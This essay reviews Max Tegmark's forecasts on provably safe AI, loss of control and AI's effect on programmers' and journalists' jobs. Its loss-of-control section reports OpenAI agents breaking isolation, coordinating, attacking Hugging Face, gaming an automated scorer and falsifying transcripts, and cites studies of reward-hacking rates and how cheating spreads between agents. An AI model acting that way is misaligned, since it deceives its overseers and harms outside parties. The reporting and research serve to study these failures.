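The idea works because finding a proof is far harder than checking one. Every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check each line without understanding the argument. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said such a checker could be as short as 350 lines of Python. People can inspect that much code even when the proof is too long to read.

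Yudkowsky, an earlier guest of Fridman's, had objected that a superintelligence could lie in its proof. Tegmark replied that the proof checker is code, so it can't be persuaded. He said that even a superintelligence could not prove that there are only finitely many primes.

Machine-checked mathematics has advanced a great deal since the interview. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a major problem that had been open for 167 years. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned the announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude, which he planned to cover the following week.

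Program verification also takes less work than it once did. In 2009 researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification, which took about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark now promotes what he calls "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof that it complies. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, reports that language models of the time succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automated verification, but on only 27% in Lean.

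Nobody has published a comparable proof about the behaviour of a frontier model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. A frontier model has many orders of magnitude more parameters, and its tasks lack such a simple definition of a right answer.

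The main objection to the scheme is this missing definition. To prove that an AI will never harm people, someone must first define "harm" and "people" in mathematics. Madhav thought the idea "too vague to be useful". *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a longer critique, argues that we do not yet know how to state formally what we want in the real world. Its example is a program with a proof that it will stop within a day. If the program can rewrite itself while running, and the proof did not account for this, the machine may carry on anyway, because the theorem is still correct but applies only to the original program.

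Tegmark and Steve Omohundro replied in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that useful guarantees do not require a full account of human values. They proposed starting with narrower properties, such as hardware running only code with a valid proof, or an AI shutting down unless an authorised person renews its permission. Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) has chapters on tamper-proof hardware and on "mortal" AI of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Tegmark and colleagues accepted that a guarantee also needs a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, and they allowed the guarantee to be a bound on the probability of harm.

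This answers the objection for shutdown and access to hardware, which engineers can define. It is a much weaker answer for an agent that writes emails or runs a laboratory, because the model of the world would have to include people. Tegmark's claim that a simple program can check the work of a much stronger reasoner has held up in mathematics, but whether such proofs can make powerful AI safe, as he also claimed, is undecided.

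### Losing control

Until such proofs exist, developers have to rely on training and monitoring. Tegmark said he was "very confident" that companies would lose control of AGI if they built it "very very soon" and as a black box. He expected the danger to come from pushing hard towards a single measurable goal, not from malicious machines. He cited a colleague's mathematical proof that doing so eventually makes things worse, because the goal always leaves out something that matters.

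In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents behaved much as this argument predicts. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some impossible to solve. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

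METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports said they were after the answers, but METR found that they already had a way to produce those. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each problem legitimately, but OpenAI had not switched that check on. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

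Forlini (2026) gives the timeline of the attack in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They studied one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

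Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She also noted that the agents involved were not trying very hard to be sneaky and had no long-term plan. Readers replied that OpenAI could simply have tested the agents on machines with no internet connection.

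Cheating on tests is common, but some models do it far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами…* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. Open-weight models were among those that cheated most often.

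The low figures suggest that developers can train much of this behaviour away, which counts against Tegmark's confidence. But a low rate per agent is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, about ten would cheat on average, and the chance that none did would be roughly 1 in 15,000.

Agents that share their work are not independent, either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

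The incident makes Tegmark's forecast more credible than it was in 2023, because parts of the predicted mechanism occurred. Developers trained systems they did not fully understand, the systems pursued a score by means nobody intended, and the company did not know for about a week. The forecast is still undecided, because its condition has not clearly been met. AI that leads a quarter of one company's research under supervision does not yet match people across most mental work. OpenAI also did not lose control permanently. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the company has since tightened its isolation and monitoring.

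Tegmark guessed that no humans would remain afterward. People had driven other species extinct by destroying their habitats, without hating them, and he thought a more capable species might do the same to us. He compared humanity to Neanderthals raising *Homo sapiens* babies and assuming the babies were harmless because they were cute. The Hugging Face agents worked toward a better test score and showed no sign of having a goal that would require removing people. Their behavior is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and the extinction forecast remains unresolved.

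## What he said about programmers, journalists and other workers

Tegmark told Fridman that automation was now reaching interesting jobs. He said coding and journalism would be "crushed", that programmers' salaries would start to drop, and that employers would need fewer programmers even if they produced more software. He gave no dates. According to the summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Fridman felt that coding assistants were about a year from making him five to ten times faster at coding, and Tegmark used the lower number to argue that AI would speed up its own development.

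"Crushed" is a strong word, so it should count as borne out only after a large and lasting fall in jobs or pay, not just a few bad years for hiring.

### Faster programmers and the demand for software

The number of programmers employers need equals the output demanded divided by the output per programmer. If each programmer produces twice as much and demand rises by 30%, employers need 65% as many programmers (1.3/2). If demand doubles, no jobs disappear. With Fridman's fivefold speed-up, demand would have to grow fivefold to keep everyone employed.

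Demand also depends on productivity, because faster programmers make software cheaper. Suppose that when output per programmer rises by a factor of A, the price of software falls by the same factor and demand grows by a factor of A raised to the power e. The number of programmers needed then changes by a factor of A raised to the power e − 1, so it falls if e is below 1 and rises if e is above 1. In the example with a 30% rise in demand, e is about 0.38. Tegmark was in effect assuming that e is below 1 for software. That is far from obvious, since a lot of useful software has never been written because it would cost too much.

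Studies of programmers' output give very different values for A. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and colleagues did not later reverse a larger share of them. The developers do not seem to have padded the count, because their gains began only when each of them started using AI, and output took about nine months of use to double. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting the same work into more requests would have made them smaller. But the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the researchers could not tell how many of the extra bug fixes repaired faults in new AI-written code.

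Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, and by a cumulative 180% once developers also had autonomous agents. The gains were smaller at later stages of the work. The same developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reported. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They think the stages that depend on people limit the overall gains, and estimate that extra AI effort is a poor substitute for missing human effort.

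Commits and pull requests measure activity, which is not always useful. A pull request may fix a fault the previous one introduced, and a commit may belong to a program nobody uses. Releases are a better measure of useful output, though still imperfect. If A is 1.3, as the releases suggest, a 30% rise in demand would save every job. If A is 2.8, as the commits suggest, demand would have to nearly triple. The flat use of apps is the best evidence for Tegmark, because it suggests that consumers do not want much more software. However, companies write a lot of software for their own use, which app marketplaces do not count.

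### Programmers' jobs and pay

US statistics separate computer programmers, who mostly write and test code, from software developers, who also design the software. The table combines May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the latest official release, with the bureau's May 2022 figures and the pay series republished in WageDex's *Computer Programmers Salary*. Real pay is adjusted for a rise of about 10% in consumer prices over the three years.

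| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, May 2022 | 132,740 | 1,534,790 |
| Jobs, May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Change in jobs | −31% | +10% |
| Median pay, May 2022 | $97,800 | $127,260 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Change in nominal pay | +2.6% | +6.9% |
| Change in real pay | −6.7% | −2.8% |

Computer programmers and software developers together gained about 113,000 jobs from 2022 to 2025, a rise of nearly 7%. The figures for programmers alone seem to support Tegmark, but that occupation had already shrunk by 33% in the three years before May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Employers have probably been moving the work, or just the job title, to software development.

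The official count is slow to show changes because each release pools six surveys spread over three years. The May 2025 figures include answers from as early as November 2022 and predate the strongest coding agents. They also leave out the self-employed.

The household survey, in which people describe their own work, gives different results for pay. *Employed full time* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 422,000 full-time programmers in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025. FRED lists their median weekly pay as $1,772 in 2022 and $2,043 in 2025, a rise of about 5% after inflation. The employers' survey is the better guide because the household survey's sample is small and far more people call themselves programmers than employers classify as programmers.

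The forecast that salaries would start to drop is not borne out, because nominal pay rose in both surveys. Read as a forecast about real pay, it could be called partly borne out, but inflation can lower real pay without any effect from AI. The claim that employers would need fewer programmers is undecided. Total employment had grown by May 2025, but the official figures do not yet cover the period when AI became able to do whole programming tasks.

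In more recent data, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026. The recovery may already have ended, since Rachitsky (2026) wrote in *State of the tech job market* in November that "engineering demand has stalled".

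### Young workers and the rival explanations

The clearest sign of damage is among people starting their careers. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first reported it in August 2025 and have since extended their data to June 2026. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), they used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

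Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Firms had mainly cut back on hiring young people and had not dismissed more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks.

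Other causes could explain a weak market for programmers. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by July 2023, which made it expensive to fund companies that weren't yet profitable. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* points out that no other industry hired so frantically and then cut back so hard.

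The third cause is a tax change that, from 2022, required US companies to spread the deduction for software development over five years. A company with $1 million in revenue that spent all of it on developers' salaries could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in federal tax (21% of $900,000) despite making no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, so part of the later recovery in postings may be due to that change.

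These causes explain the slump in postings better than AI does. Indeed's Hiring Lab notes that postings for occupations exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT was released, and that the same occupations have generally recovered the most over the past year, as coding agents spread.

Interest rates, over-hiring and the tax rule explain the gap among the young less well. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring and the tax rule would have mattered most. In the sample they use to check earlier trends, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed that difference.

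Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at what universities teach. The data don't show which. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists call them descriptive patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

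Tegmark's claim that coding would be crushed was partly right. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and starting a career in programming has become harder, probably in part because of AI, though the size of its effect is unclear. But the profession as a whole was larger in 2025 than at the time of the interview.

### Journalism

Journalism had been shrinking for well over a decade before the interview, mainly because advertisers moved to the internet. Pew Research Center estimates that US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 16,000 announced job cuts in US news in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 3,100 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

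The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expected jobs for reporters and journalists to decline. In September 2022, it forecast a 9% fall over ten years. For 2024 to 2034, it forecast a 4% fall. In August 2026, the bureau added in *Employment Projections* (2026) that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media.

AI's clearest effect on journalism has been on the number of readers. Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results for all US users in May 2024. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. People may see summaries more often on questions that need no click, so the difference may overstate the effect somewhat. The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by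 about a third in the year to November 2025. Google disputes such findings and says the total clicks it sends to websites have been fairly stable.

Losing traffic can lead publishers to cut jobs. Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive blamed drops in traffic beyond the company's control. Its visits from search had fallen 55% in three years, but that period began two years before the AI summaries arrived, so AI cannot account for the whole decline.

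Tegmark expected AI to take over journalists' work. So far it has hurt them more by using their reporting to answer readers' questions, so fewer people visit the sites that pay for that reporting. His forecast was partly right, since AI has worsened journalism's long decline, but most of the lost jobs disappeared before the interview.

### Workers whom nobody needs

These forecasts reflected Tegmark's broader argument that groups of people whom others no longer need have usually fared badly. He expected the same for most of humanity if machines did all the work. Workers can bargain because their employer loses something when they leave, but they lose that leverage if a machine can replace them the next day at little cost.

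Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reported that the white-collar sectors of finance, insurance, information and business services, which together produce over 40% of US output, had kept growing while losing jobs since late 2022. The institute attributed this to companies correcting their pandemic over-hiring, streamlining operations and automating more work, partly with AI.

AI is only one of these causes, so the lost jobs are weak evidence about its effects. Still, output is rising with fewer workers, as we would expect if Tegmark's argument is right. Weak hiring also reduces the bargaining power of people who have jobs, because they have fewer other jobs to move to.

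Pay does not yet show such a loss of power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment rather than base pay, although their measure excludes bonuses and shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 5.9 million more US jobs by 2035, but this is not evidence against Tegmark because the forecast assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace.

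The argument also leaves out politics. Retired people do little paid work but receive pensions in every rich democracy, partly because they vote. Most people would have to lose political power as well as their jobs to fare as badly as Tegmark feared. He did worry about this, and told Fridman that AI weapons could let a very few people dominate everyone else. His claim about bargaining power is still unsettled, because employers still need most workers.
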